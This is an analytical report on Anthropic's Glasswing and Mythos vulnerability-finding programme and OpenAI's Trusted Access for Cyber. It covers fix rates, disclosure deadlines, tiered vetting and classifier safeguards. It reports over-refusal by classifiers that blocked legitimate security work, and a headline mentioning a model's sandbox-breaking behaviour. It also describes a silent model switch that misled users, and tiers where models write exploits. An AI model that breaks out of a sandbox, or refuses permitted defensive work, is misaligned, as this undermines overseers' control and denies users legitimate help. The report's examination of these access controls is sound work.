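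In October Anthropic announced much larger figures: partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and its own open-source scanning had found 5,500 more by October. Over 33,000 of these had so far been rated high or critical. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners had answered the survey behind their figure. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that 33 did.

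That is about a sixth of the 200 or so members that Glasswing had after June. If the others, which supplied no data, did equally well, the real total would be about six times the reported one, so "at least five times" is roughly what simple scaling gives. But this estimate is a guess, because organisations with a lot to report are probably more likely to answer a survey, and a few very large software companies could account for most of the 129,000.

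In 12 days, an analyst at Booz Allen, a US government contractor, used Mythos Preview to review eight live systems with code spread over 138 repositories. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix* (2026), the firm thinks a larger team would otherwise have needed several months.

Far more flaws were found than fixed. Punto Informatico puts the patches released by October at just over 9,300, or about one for every 14 or 15 flaws. The real gap may be smaller, because one patch can remove several flaws, but it is still wide. This supports Ee and Kraprayoon's claim that access to a model can't replace other help. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the best example of an organisation that fixed what it found. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version, over ten times more than it had found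 two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla already had paid engineers who knew the code and a browser that updates itself, so it only needed help finding the flaws.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check very little of this. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that they can measure only the open-source findings. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly fixes it, the flaw never appears in Anthropic's public record. Cloudflare's figure of 2,000 bugs is its own count, from systems that only it can inspect.

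The severity ratings are also uncertain, because Anthropic did not say who rated the partners' 10,000 flaws. It did publish a check of a sample of its own open-source findings, carried out mostly by outside security firms. More than a third of the flaws in that sample were false alarms or less serious than the model had estimated. The partners may have rated their flaws more carefully, since they know their own code, but outsiders cannot tell.

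Some of the evidence is public. The developers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux have patched the flaws described above, and Anthropic has published technical details of some patched flaws for specialists to examine. Firefox is open source, so anyone can look for Mozilla's fixes in its code. AISI tested the model independently. The security firm VulnCheck searched the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities (CVEs) for entries that credit Anthropic. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442, about 0.5 per cent of the year's entries. Attackers are known to have exploited two of them. The true total is probably higher than 442, because a partner that finds a flaw in its own product does not need to credit Anthropic.

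For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document, and changing a single letter produces a completely different string. Once the flaw is fixed and Anthropic releases the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that Anthropic had the same text in April. Until then, nobody can tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

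Anthropic is holding back the rest because of coordinated disclosure, which keeps a flaw private for an agreed period. By convention this is 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner, so that users have time to install the patch. A flaw found on the day of the launch could stay private until 6 July if nobody fixed it, or until mid-June if a patch came out on 1 May. Anthropic could say little about individual flaws in its May report without putting users at risk.

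On 8 June, Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and well-known writer on security, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that there was "something fishy" about the data, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but gave no data to support this.

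The 90 days had not yet passed when he wrote, so the absence of technical descriptions was no sign of anything wrong. But Anthropic could have published much more about the partners' results without helping an attacker, including how the partners rated severity, whether they removed duplicates, and how many of the 10,000 flaws they had fixed. It gave similar figures for its own open-source work. Later figures also support Schneier's complaint. By November, according to VulnCheck, Anthropic had made public only about a fifth of its nearly 38,000 open-source findings. Almost 12,000 of the findings dated from September or later, so the usual waiting period would still apply to them, but many older ones were also unpublished.

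### Why start with so few

The case for giving the model to a small group rests partly on how companies reuse software. When FFmpeg's developers fix a flaw, they fix it for every product that adopts the new version. Giving the model to a few organisations that maintain widely reused code could therefore protect far more people than giving it to the same number of hospitals. The products' makers and users still have to install the patch, but they don't need the model for that.

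A small group is also easier to secure. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a one in a thousand chance of letting a criminal use its account in a given month. With 50 members, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is about 5 per cent. With 200 it is about 18 per cent, and with 5,000 it is over 99 per cent. A stolen account is less serious than a stolen model, because members reach Mythos through an online service and Anthropic can cut off the account. But a criminal could still find several useful flaws before anyone noticed.

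Defenders need early access more than once. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each round of work with a new Claude model during 2026 had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. Yet he says in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, found bugs at roughly twice the rate of the previous version. If other software behaves like Firefox, defenders will have to search their code again with each new model, preferably before attackers get it.

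Anthropic never presented Glasswing's 200 or so members as enough. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, at least a thousand times as many. It also expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. If Glasswing kept growing at the rate of its first expansion, 150 organisations in two months, it would add about a thousand more by June 2027.

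### One model in two versions

On 9 June, a week after the expansion, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered Glasswing's members an upgrade to Claude Mythos 5. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Each request to Fable goes through classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests. If a classifier flags a cybersecurity request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so a user who asks for an exploit gets at best the weaker model's help. Mythos 5 has fewer of these restrictions.

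The timing is odd, because on 2 June Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a public release. A possible explanation is in the same announcement, which describes the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise. Anthropic gave up much of the precision in Fable's safeguards. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the classifiers would also catch some legitimate security work (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). A defender who wanted to test her own company's network was likely to get the weaker model.

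Days later, a US government order took both versions offline for a time. The approach survived, and Anthropic has since made the classifiers less strict. According to Anthropic figures reported by Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before, which would mean that most of the blocks it removed were mistakes.

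In August Anthropic began sharing some of Mythos's security skill without letting users give the model instructions. It let companies on its enterprise plan use Mythos 5 in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code, lists the flaws and suggests patches. The customer chooses the code and receives the findings but cannot ask the model for an exploit, and a person must approve every patch. Anthropic considers this much safer than direct access because most of the danger comes from users who can steer the model.

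Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos into products that hospitals, utilities and banks already use, much as Ee and colleagues had recommended.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Direct access to Mythos widened in October. Since the spring Anthropic had also run a free scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, that let vetted professionals use its weaker Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on 6 October, added Mythos to the scheme and divided the scheme into three tiers. Glasswing's members moved into the highest tier, so Glasswing is now in effect part of a larger programme.

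| Tier | What it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but longer at present |
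| Specialized Access | Authorised, high-risk tests on systems such as power grids and flight controls | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the guide for applicants, describes the vetting process. An individual applying for Defense Access must provide a passport or similar document and describe their work, and may have to take a photograph of themselves. A small testing firm without industry accreditation that applies for Red Team Access must have been in business for a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates and show evidence of recent work. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government.

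By default, approval covers only an organisation's own systems. A security company that wants to use Mythos for its clients needs separate permission for each service or product. The company can have its staff use the model and deliver the finished work, or it can sell a defensive product whose users never prompt the model directly. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt Mythos themselves.

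Anthropic may also refuse applicants who mainly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies or the police, or who work in countries where someone could force them to hand over access, according to an October version of the same guide. The company normally keeps members' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

The programme has continued to grow, and on 30 November Anthropic opened it to US public-sector security teams that use Amazon's cloud service for government. Mythos has also become about two-thirds cheaper. Mythos Preview launched at $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives starting prices of $8 and $40 for the newest version.

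How narrow Anthropic has kept access depends on the use. Anyone can use the underlying model for ordinary programming through Fable. A company on the enterprise plan can have Mythos search its code without being vetted. A volunteer maintainer, whom IAPS's criteria would probably have excluded, can apply for Defense Access and use Mythos to confirm a reported flaw. But only vetted organisations can use it to write exploits, with at most 75 users each. In six months Anthropic moved from narrow managed access to a wide version with a narrow top tier, and it opened up defensive uses much more than offensive ones.

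### Who decides

In *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, objects to the whole approach. It argues that restrictions give control over AI to a few companies and US agencies, and draw attention and money away from repairing weak systems. It would put those repairs first and keep AI development more open. But it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind.

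The argument about money is hard to prove. The Stimson Center mentions that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, but doesn't show that restrictions on AI led to the proposal. Anthropic's restrictions also came with some money for defenders, although most of it was credits for Anthropic's own product.

The concern about power is better supported. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that security companies now compete partly on which models they can get. Selective access also benefits Anthropic commercially, because it lets the company sell a model it considers too dangerous for general release. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

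Developers can also use their control over a model for other purposes, as Anthropic soon did with Fable 5. Besides its safeguards on hacking and biology, the model had safeguards against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Suspected distillation was the only case in which Fable switched to the weaker model without notifying the user. AI researchers complained that Anthropic was misleading its users and obstructing open research. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the release.

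In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be the best place for large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also have chosen Glasswing's members. Anthropic still chooses them, and for the highest tier it consults only the US government. A European grid operator that wants to test its control systems with Mythos therefore has to satisfy an American company, in a review that involves the US government.

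## What happened to the flaws found in open-source software

Anthropic's search of open-source software is easier to check than the Glasswing partners' work, because Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of how many flaws it has found, reported and seen patched. Patches have not kept pace with discoveries, which suggests that defenders need more than a strong model.

### From candidate to patch

Claude first produces a candidate, which is an unchecked crash or suspected flaw. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, decides whether it is real and how serious it is, and writes a report for the project's maintainer. Anthropic sends unchecked candidates to maintainers who ask for everything at once. The maintainer may then write and release a patch.

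The May figures below come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message that copied the dashboard's text to a security mailing list. The figures in the later column come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic last updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

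| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By May, about one candidate in 14 had reached a maintainer, and maintainers had patched 6 per cent of those. The figures were somewhat better for serious flaws. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 candidates high or critical, and reviewers had checked 1,752 of them. They judged 1,587 (90.6 per cent) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4 per cent) to be high or critical. Anthropic applied the 62.4 per cent to all 6,202 and predicted nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That prediction would be too high if the reviewers started with the most promising candidates, because the unchecked ones would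 then be less likely to be serious.

Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws by then, and that maintainers had patched 75 of them, about 14 per cent. It had not yet reported another 827 confirmed serious flaws.

Anthropic still had a backlog of unreported findings in November. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had sent out only 1,862 reports after review. Some of the rest were already reported by others, which the firms still count as real bugs. But Anthropic acknowledges that it is holding back many real bugs because it lacks the capacity to report them. Maintainers can't fix flaws they don't know about, so the fix rate depends on Anthropic's reviewing and reporting as well as the maintainers' work.

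### 217 fixes or 629

Anthropic also publishes a ledger with a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. On 9 November VulnCheck published a count from this ledger. Of 37,966 findings, Anthropic had listed 7,349 and marked 217 as fixed. Patrick Garrity, the researcher who did the count, thought this looked like "a staggering failure".

VulnCheck sells intelligence about vulnerabilities, including which ones attackers use, so it has a commercial interest in showing that knowing which flaws matter is more useful than a long list of findings. Anyone can repeat its count from the ledger, though, so there is more reason to question its choice of comparison than the count itself.

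The 217 fixed flaws are 0.6 per cent of the 37,966 findings, but most of those findings are candidates that no human has reviewed, and some will turn out to be wrong. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a smaller total of 5,276, which is the number of findings in the ledger after removing 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. About 4 per cent of these have been fixed. The article describes the 5,276 as validated, unique vulnerabilities, but they can't all be validated, because most of the reports Anthropic had sent by then went out without review.

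Three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave 629 patches, almost three times VulnCheck's 217, among 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects. The same numbers were already on Anthropic's dashboard on 2 November, the date of the ledger that VulnCheck used, so the higher figure doesn't reflect patches made later that month. The two counts cover nearly the same reports and differ almost entirely in how many have a patch. VulnCheck's 217 fixed vulnerabilities and the 4,866 that maintainers had received but not fixed add up to 5,083, four fewer than Anthropic's total.

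| Compared with | Number | Rate with 217 fixes | Rate with 629 fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Ledger entries, minus duplicates and withdrawals | 5,276 | 4.1% | 11.9% |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 5,087 | 4.3% | 12.4% |

Anthropic doesn't explain why the dashboard shows more patches than the ledger. One possible reason is delay. Anthropic reveals a flaw's details only when its disclosure window closes, normally about 45 days after a patch, and it may not mark the flaw as fixed on the ledger until then. But this can't easily explain the whole gap. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard already showed 421 patches in early September, while the ledger showed 202. By 2 November the 45 days had passed for all 421, yet the ledger had reached only 217. Garrity suspects that Anthropic uses AI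 to help keep the ledger and doesn't check it enough.

The higher figure is probably closer to the truth. VulnCheck's search found 442 catalogue entries that credit Anthropic, twice the number of fixes on the ledger, and developers usually publish such an entry along with a patch. The ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months, so VulnCheck concluded that repairs had stalled, but the dashboard added 208 patches over about the same period. At the dashboard's pace, maintainers would still need more than three years to work through the 4,458 reports without a known patch, even if Anthropic sent no more.

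### What the count leaves out

In May Anthropic gave three reasons why its figure for patches was low. It had sent most of the reports recently, so the usual 90 days were not over. Some maintainers also fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, the public notice that describes it. Anthropic then has Claude search the code for the patch, and it expects to miss some. Finally, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview was adding work to an already overloaded system.

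The first reason is now weaker. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, 967 of the reports would still have had no known patch on 2 November, more than five months later. Some of these are duplicates, and others describe bugs that the maintainer doesn't consider dangerous, so the number of neglected flaws is smaller. But Schneier was right in June that maintainers had patched almost none of the findings, and the problem has not been solved by waiting.

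Anthropic also said in May that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. An average like this covers only patched bugs. If a maintainer has fixed one flaw in ten days and left nine others unpatched for a year, the average is still ten days.

The count is too generous in one respect, because it includes patches that projects have released but users may not have installed.

### Developers who fix their own code

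Some developers fixed flaws much faster. Mozilla's 271 fixes in Firefox 150 were nearly three times as many as all the open-source patches on Anthropic's dashboard in May. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning a company's own code, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. The customers used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the model's strength can't explain the difference.

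Anthropic attributes the slow repair largely to ownership. A company that finds a flaw in its own program can assign an engineer that afternoon. It doesn't have to write a report for an outside maintainer, convince them the flaw is real or agree on a publication date. When Anthropic finds a flaw in someone else's project, the repair falls to a maintainer who may be a volunteer with another job. Firefox is open source too, so open code is not what slows repair. Mozilla has paid engineers and decides what goes into the next release.

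The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from ownership or staff. Anthropic has not published how many flaws Claude Security found, so nobody can calculate a fix rate from the 2,100 patches. It hasn't published their severity either, and 2,100 small repairs could take less work than 600 difficult ones. The customers had also chosen to use a security tool, which suggests they had staff ready to act on its results. Nobody has given the same flaws to a paid team and an unpaid one. EconoTimes mentions 18,000 repairs Anthropic made to its own systems, but gives no total for the flaws found, so that fix rate can't be calculated either.

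Having engineers and control of the code doesn't guarantee quick repairs when there are thousands of flaws to fix. Most of the Glasswing partners searched software they build or maintain themselves, and many are rich companies, yet the 129,000 vulnerabilities that CNA reported far outnumbered the patches known by October. But companies may not announce every repair.

The contrast suggests that help would make the most difference in fixing flaws. A volunteer with a better model will find more flaws in the code he maintains, but he will have no more time to fix them. Paying for a second maintainer who can approve patches would address that shortage directly.

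### What the reports cost maintainers

By May several maintainers had told Anthropic that they had no spare capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. They were already dealing with large numbers of worthless AI-generated reports from other people. The lead developer of curl, a free data-transfer program included in a great deal of other software, saw security reports double within a year, according to an article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

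Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said that Anthropic's Mythos gave him five findings in May, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. By 6 November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck counted 34 of them as published, and curl had decided on 25 of those. It found that 19, about three quarters, were not vulnerabilities, and confirmed the other six as low-severity vulnerabilities.

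These results are far from the 94.2 per cent of reviewed findings that Anthropic lists as real. Part of the gap arises because a bug counts as real if an outside firm confirms that it exists, even if the maintainer decides that no attacker could reach it. The figure also leaves out unreviewed reports. And curl is only one project, so its rejection rate may be unusual.

Severity ratings show a similar pattern. Outside firms gave the same rating as Claude for 88 per cent of the ledger findings they reviewed, but maintainers tended to rate flaws lower. According to Garrity, of the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude put 91.5 per cent in the top two categories and maintainers put 51.3 per cent there. Anthropic says that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude does not have when it rates a flaw. Maintainers use those rules to decide what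 to fix first, so an inflated rating can delay a more urgent repair.

Anthropic reported the same flaw to some maintainers more than once. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, and says that many duplicates had already been sent to maintainers as reports. VulnCheck instead took the rise in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. In early October Anthropic put the number of reports it had sent without review at nearly 5,000. After it removed duplicates and withdrawn findings, 3,225 were left, so up to a third of these reports may have wasted maintainers' time.

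Anthropic has nevertheless moved further towards unreviewed reports. On 8 October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that maintainers can sign up for. By then Anthropic had found more than 29,000 suspected flaws and reviewed about 6,000 by hand, and it said that human checking was slowing it down. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Claude scans a project and the maintainers get reports by email that nobody at Anthropic has checked. Each report explains a suspected flaw, how to reproduce it and sometimes how to fix it. Later scans look for new flaws and for ones that Claude missed before.

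Maintainers can tell Claude which parts to test, which inputs might come from an attacker, how to rate severity and what sort of patch they would accept. These instructions could prevent some of the misunderstandings that Stenberg encountered. Maintainers can also pause the reports or leave the service, and an unchecked finding has no mandatory deadline.

Anthropic had outside testers assess 97 serious findings from an early version, covering 48 projects. They found that 85 met its standard for reporting, 11 were real but repeated known issues or other findings, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, called AI reports from about 18 months earlier "appalling". He found Anthropic's reports as good as those from people and sometimes better, especially when they included an exploit that an engineer could run straight away.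 The testers looked only at findings rated high or critical, and Anthropic published the result itself, so it doesn't negate Stenberg's experience. The usefulness of the reports may vary a lot between projects.

Anthropic intends OSS Scanner for teams that can already keep up with serious, verified reports and have time for more. This is sensible because a team that is behind on its repairs gains little from a longer list. But it means the service mainly helps projects with people to spare and offers nothing to overworked volunteers, who can choose not to join.

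### Why secrecy protects less than it did

Coordinated disclosure depends on a flaw staying secret while someone fixes it, which is reasonable if nobody else is likely to find it in the meantime. Even before AI models could do this work, different people sometimes found the same flaw independently. In *Over 95% of the 1,600 vulnerabilities discovered by Google's Project Zero*, Mayersen cites a study of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in which 15 to 20 per cent had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android, the figure was 20 per cent within 90 days.

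AI models make it more likely that several people will find the same flaw independently, because many people can ask similar models to search the same code. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, was the eleventh person in six weeks to report a flaw that let customers of an online shop pay nothing. In another case, a researcher agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw secret for five days while they prepared patches. Others who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor was ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

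Other people had already found some of the flaws that Anthropic reported. In June VulnCheck noted that the security company AISLE had found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. By September Garrity had counted 18 flaws on the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic's report reached them. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that the company's reward programme for outside researchers now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. That figure doesn't show how likely rediscovery is, because the total number of reports may have grown as well. Anthropic says that the rate of rediscovery is rising, but the coverage of its announcement gives no number.

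If AI makes rediscovery more frequent, long deadlines for patching become riskier. Suppose a flaw has a 20 per cent chance of being rediscovered within 90 days, and the risk is the same every day. Its chance of being rediscovered within 30 days is then about 7 per cent. If AI made rediscovery five times as frequent, those chances would rise to 67 per cent in 90 days and 31 per cent in 30. A maintainer who took three months over a patch would probably leave users exposed to someone else who knows about the flaw.

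But by the same numbers, there would still be a 69 per cent chance after 30 days that nobody else had found the flaw. If the maintainer has no patch by then, publishing the flaw reveals it to every attacker at once. A shorter deadline therefore protects users only if it makes maintainers fix flaws sooner.

### The move to 30 days

Project Zero, the Google team that searches widely used software for unknown flaws, did much to establish the 90-day period. Since 2021 it had given developers up to 90 days to release a patch and users another 30 to install it. On 13 November 2026 it dropped the extra 30 days, and it now publishes the details 90 days after reporting a flaw, even if no patch exists. The period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

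Besides the risk of rediscovery, Project Zero gives two other reasons. First, attackers can now turn a patch into an exploit almost immediately, so withholding the details for a month after the patch gives users a false sense of safety. Anand tested this with React, a popular tool for building websites. He compared the code before and after a patch and, with a language model's help, had a working exploit in 30 minutes. Second, the team now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year. It can no longer argue with each developer about whether a particular repair counts, and a fixed date removes the need to decide.

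Anthropic announced its own change on 16 November. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, maintainers will have 30 days to fix those rated high or critical and 45 days to fix others, Infosecurity Magazine reports. A year later, Project Zero's limit for serious flaws will also reach 30 days. After a patch comes out, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator. It will negotiate a longer period for software that is hard to update, such as systems that run critical infrastructure.

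Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline, arguing correctly that a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic gives less serious flaws more time. A maintainer with ten reports and time to fix only three needs to know which to fix first, and Anthropic's two deadlines at least show which ones are serious.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have enforced its old deadline strictly. In November it gave maintainers 30 more days to fix serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day limit. Anthropic will publish any that are still unfixed from 1 January 2027, as its new policy begins, according to IT之家's *AI 找漏洞太快*, a Chinese news report.

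### Whether maintainers can keep up

The developers who get the most reports from Project Zero objected to a sudden switch to shorter deadlines. They feared it would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while they were still speeding up their repairs. They also warned that a strict deadline could make them fix Project Zero's bugs before more dangerous ones reported by others, and that developers with no hope of meeting it might stop trying. Project Zero therefore phased in the shorter deadlines, giving companies over a year to prepare for the 30-day limit. Maintainers who get reports from Anthropic have about six weeks between the announcement of the new rule and the date it takes effect.

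Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, objected on the maintainers' behalf, warning in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that "eventually, the software maintainers are just going to burn out and give up". A company that misses a deadline can move engineers from other work, but a volunteer can only give up more of his free time or stop maintaining the project. If he stops, nobody may be left to approve patches for the next flaw.

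Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had fixed every bug her team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except for one that took 31. If that is typical, volunteers already fix bugs fast enough to meet the new deadline.

Silvanovich's record shows that volunteers can work quickly when the reports are good, and perhaps when there are few of them, but it may not be typical. Project Zero says it files only bugs of substantial severity, with proof that an attacker could use them. Google acknowledged years ago, in figures covered by Infosecurity Magazine, that its reports might get faster attention because developers trust the team and know it will publish. Anthropic has sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, an average of more than seven each, and curl alone received 45. Maintainers who can fix one well-documented flaw in a month may not manage dozens of reports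 in that time, many of them wrong.

Anthropic's new deadlines give maintainers some relief because they apply only to findings that a person has reviewed. In November, no one had reviewed nearly two thirds of its reports. If that proportion lasts, most reports will arrive without a publication date. Maintainers still have to read them, because any of them could describe a serious flaw that an attacker will soon find.

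In March seven technology companies, including Anthropic and Google, gave $12.5 million through the Linux Foundation to help maintainers sort and repair the flaws that AI finds. The Atlantic Council article welcomes these grants and asks AI companies to show more restraint in using open-source projects as a testing ground. Anthropic has shortened its deadlines and promised to keep sending maintainers guidance and, where possible, a draft patch, which they still have to test.

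## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber: verification on a larger scale

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing. Under the programme, people who do security work verify their identity and then get fewer refusals. Individuals could apply from the start, whereas Anthropic chose about 50 organisations to receive Mythos Preview, and individuals could not apply for Mythos until October.

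In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI explained trusted access using the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". The request could come from a programmer about to release a product or from a thief who has copied someone else's code. A filter that checks only the request has to treat them alike. If OpenAI also knows something about the person asking, it can be stricter with strangers and more helpful to defenders.

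OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, its strongest model at the time, to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as those to steal passwords, and used separate classifiers to monitor for suspicious activity. It warned that these measures might also hinder security professionals. Researchers who needed a more permissive model than they could get by verifying their identity could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and infrastructure.

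### What each user can do

By May the programme had expanded twice, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out what people at each level of access could expect.

| User | What OpenAI checks | What the model will do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Nothing specific to security work | Explain a published flaw, look for affected versions and write rules that detect attacks |
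| Verified individual | Identity | Review code, rank flaws, take malicious software apart and write an exploit to test a patch |
| Approved team | The organisation | The same as for a verified individual |
| Top-tier customer | Identity, intended use and account security, with closer monitoring | Also carry out authorised break-in tests, including on live systems |

OpenAI demonstrated the differences by asking for a working exploit, with instructions, for a known flaw in React, a tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered to write a scanner for vulnerable versions instead. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable practice server, but refused to run the exploit against a live internet address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the top-tier version, wrote a program to attack the address and tested it on the practice server.

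In the published exchange, the user gives no evidence that he owns the address or has permission to attack it. At this level, OpenAI relies on vetting the customer beforehand and monitoring what he does afterwards.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to be much better at hacking. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4-Cyber, had also added the ability to examine compiled programs without their source code, which malware analysts need because they rarely have the source. OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April, a week after Glasswing began. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it said it was expanding the whole programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. GPT-5.4-Cyber itself went first to a limited number of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

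Individuals verify their identity on OpenAI's website, while companies originally applied through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Companies can now apply from within OpenAI's products, with an administrator's approval. From June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to use a login that a fake website can't steal, while organisations could instead confirm that their own login system met that standard.

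Under OpenAI's rules, participants may work only on systems, accounts and data that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. They may not steal data, spread malicious software or attack other people's systems at any level of access. In the ordinary version of Trusted Access, OpenAI also keeps filters against hiding in a network or maintaining secret access to it.

### Controlled acceleration

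On 29 April OpenAI published its case for this system in an action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). The company rejects both unrestricted release and limiting the models to a few selected organisations. It does not name Glasswing, which was then three weeks old and the obvious example of such limited access.

OpenAI's alternative, "controlled acceleration", aims to get the best models to trusted defenders of every kind as quickly as vetting and monitoring allow. OpenAI expects hacking ability to become available worldwide as competitors adopt one another's techniques and open-source models improve. Criminals also don't need the best model. A middling one already helps them write deceptive emails, look for targets and write malware, and many of the systems they attack are old and badly patched. Keeping the best model from most defenders therefore doesn't protect them from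 attack. OpenAI adds that the people who protect a country are too varied for a short list, since they work in banks, power companies, software firms and town halls.

Anthropic also expects such models to spread, but the companies disagree about how many people should have the strongest versions in the meantime. OpenAI's remark about middling models does little to settle this, because if those models already do a lot for criminals, they can also do a lot for defenders, with little or no vetting. The remark is a good reason for defenders to hurry, but to justify giving the most dangerous version to thousands of people, OpenAI would also have to show that this version finds or fixes important flaws that the ordinary one misses, and that the additional users would act on them.

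OpenAI also makes an argument about fairness, writing in April that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants clear, objective criteria, which computers would increasingly apply. A small testing firm could then qualify by meeting a standard, without knowing anyone at OpenAI. The company would still write the standard and decide how strictly to apply it.

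Controlled acceleration also depends on being able to slow down. If the danger increases, OpenAI can block more requests, lower an account's usage limits, make users log in again, move them to a lower tier or remove them. These measures work only if OpenAI notices the danger before it causes damage.

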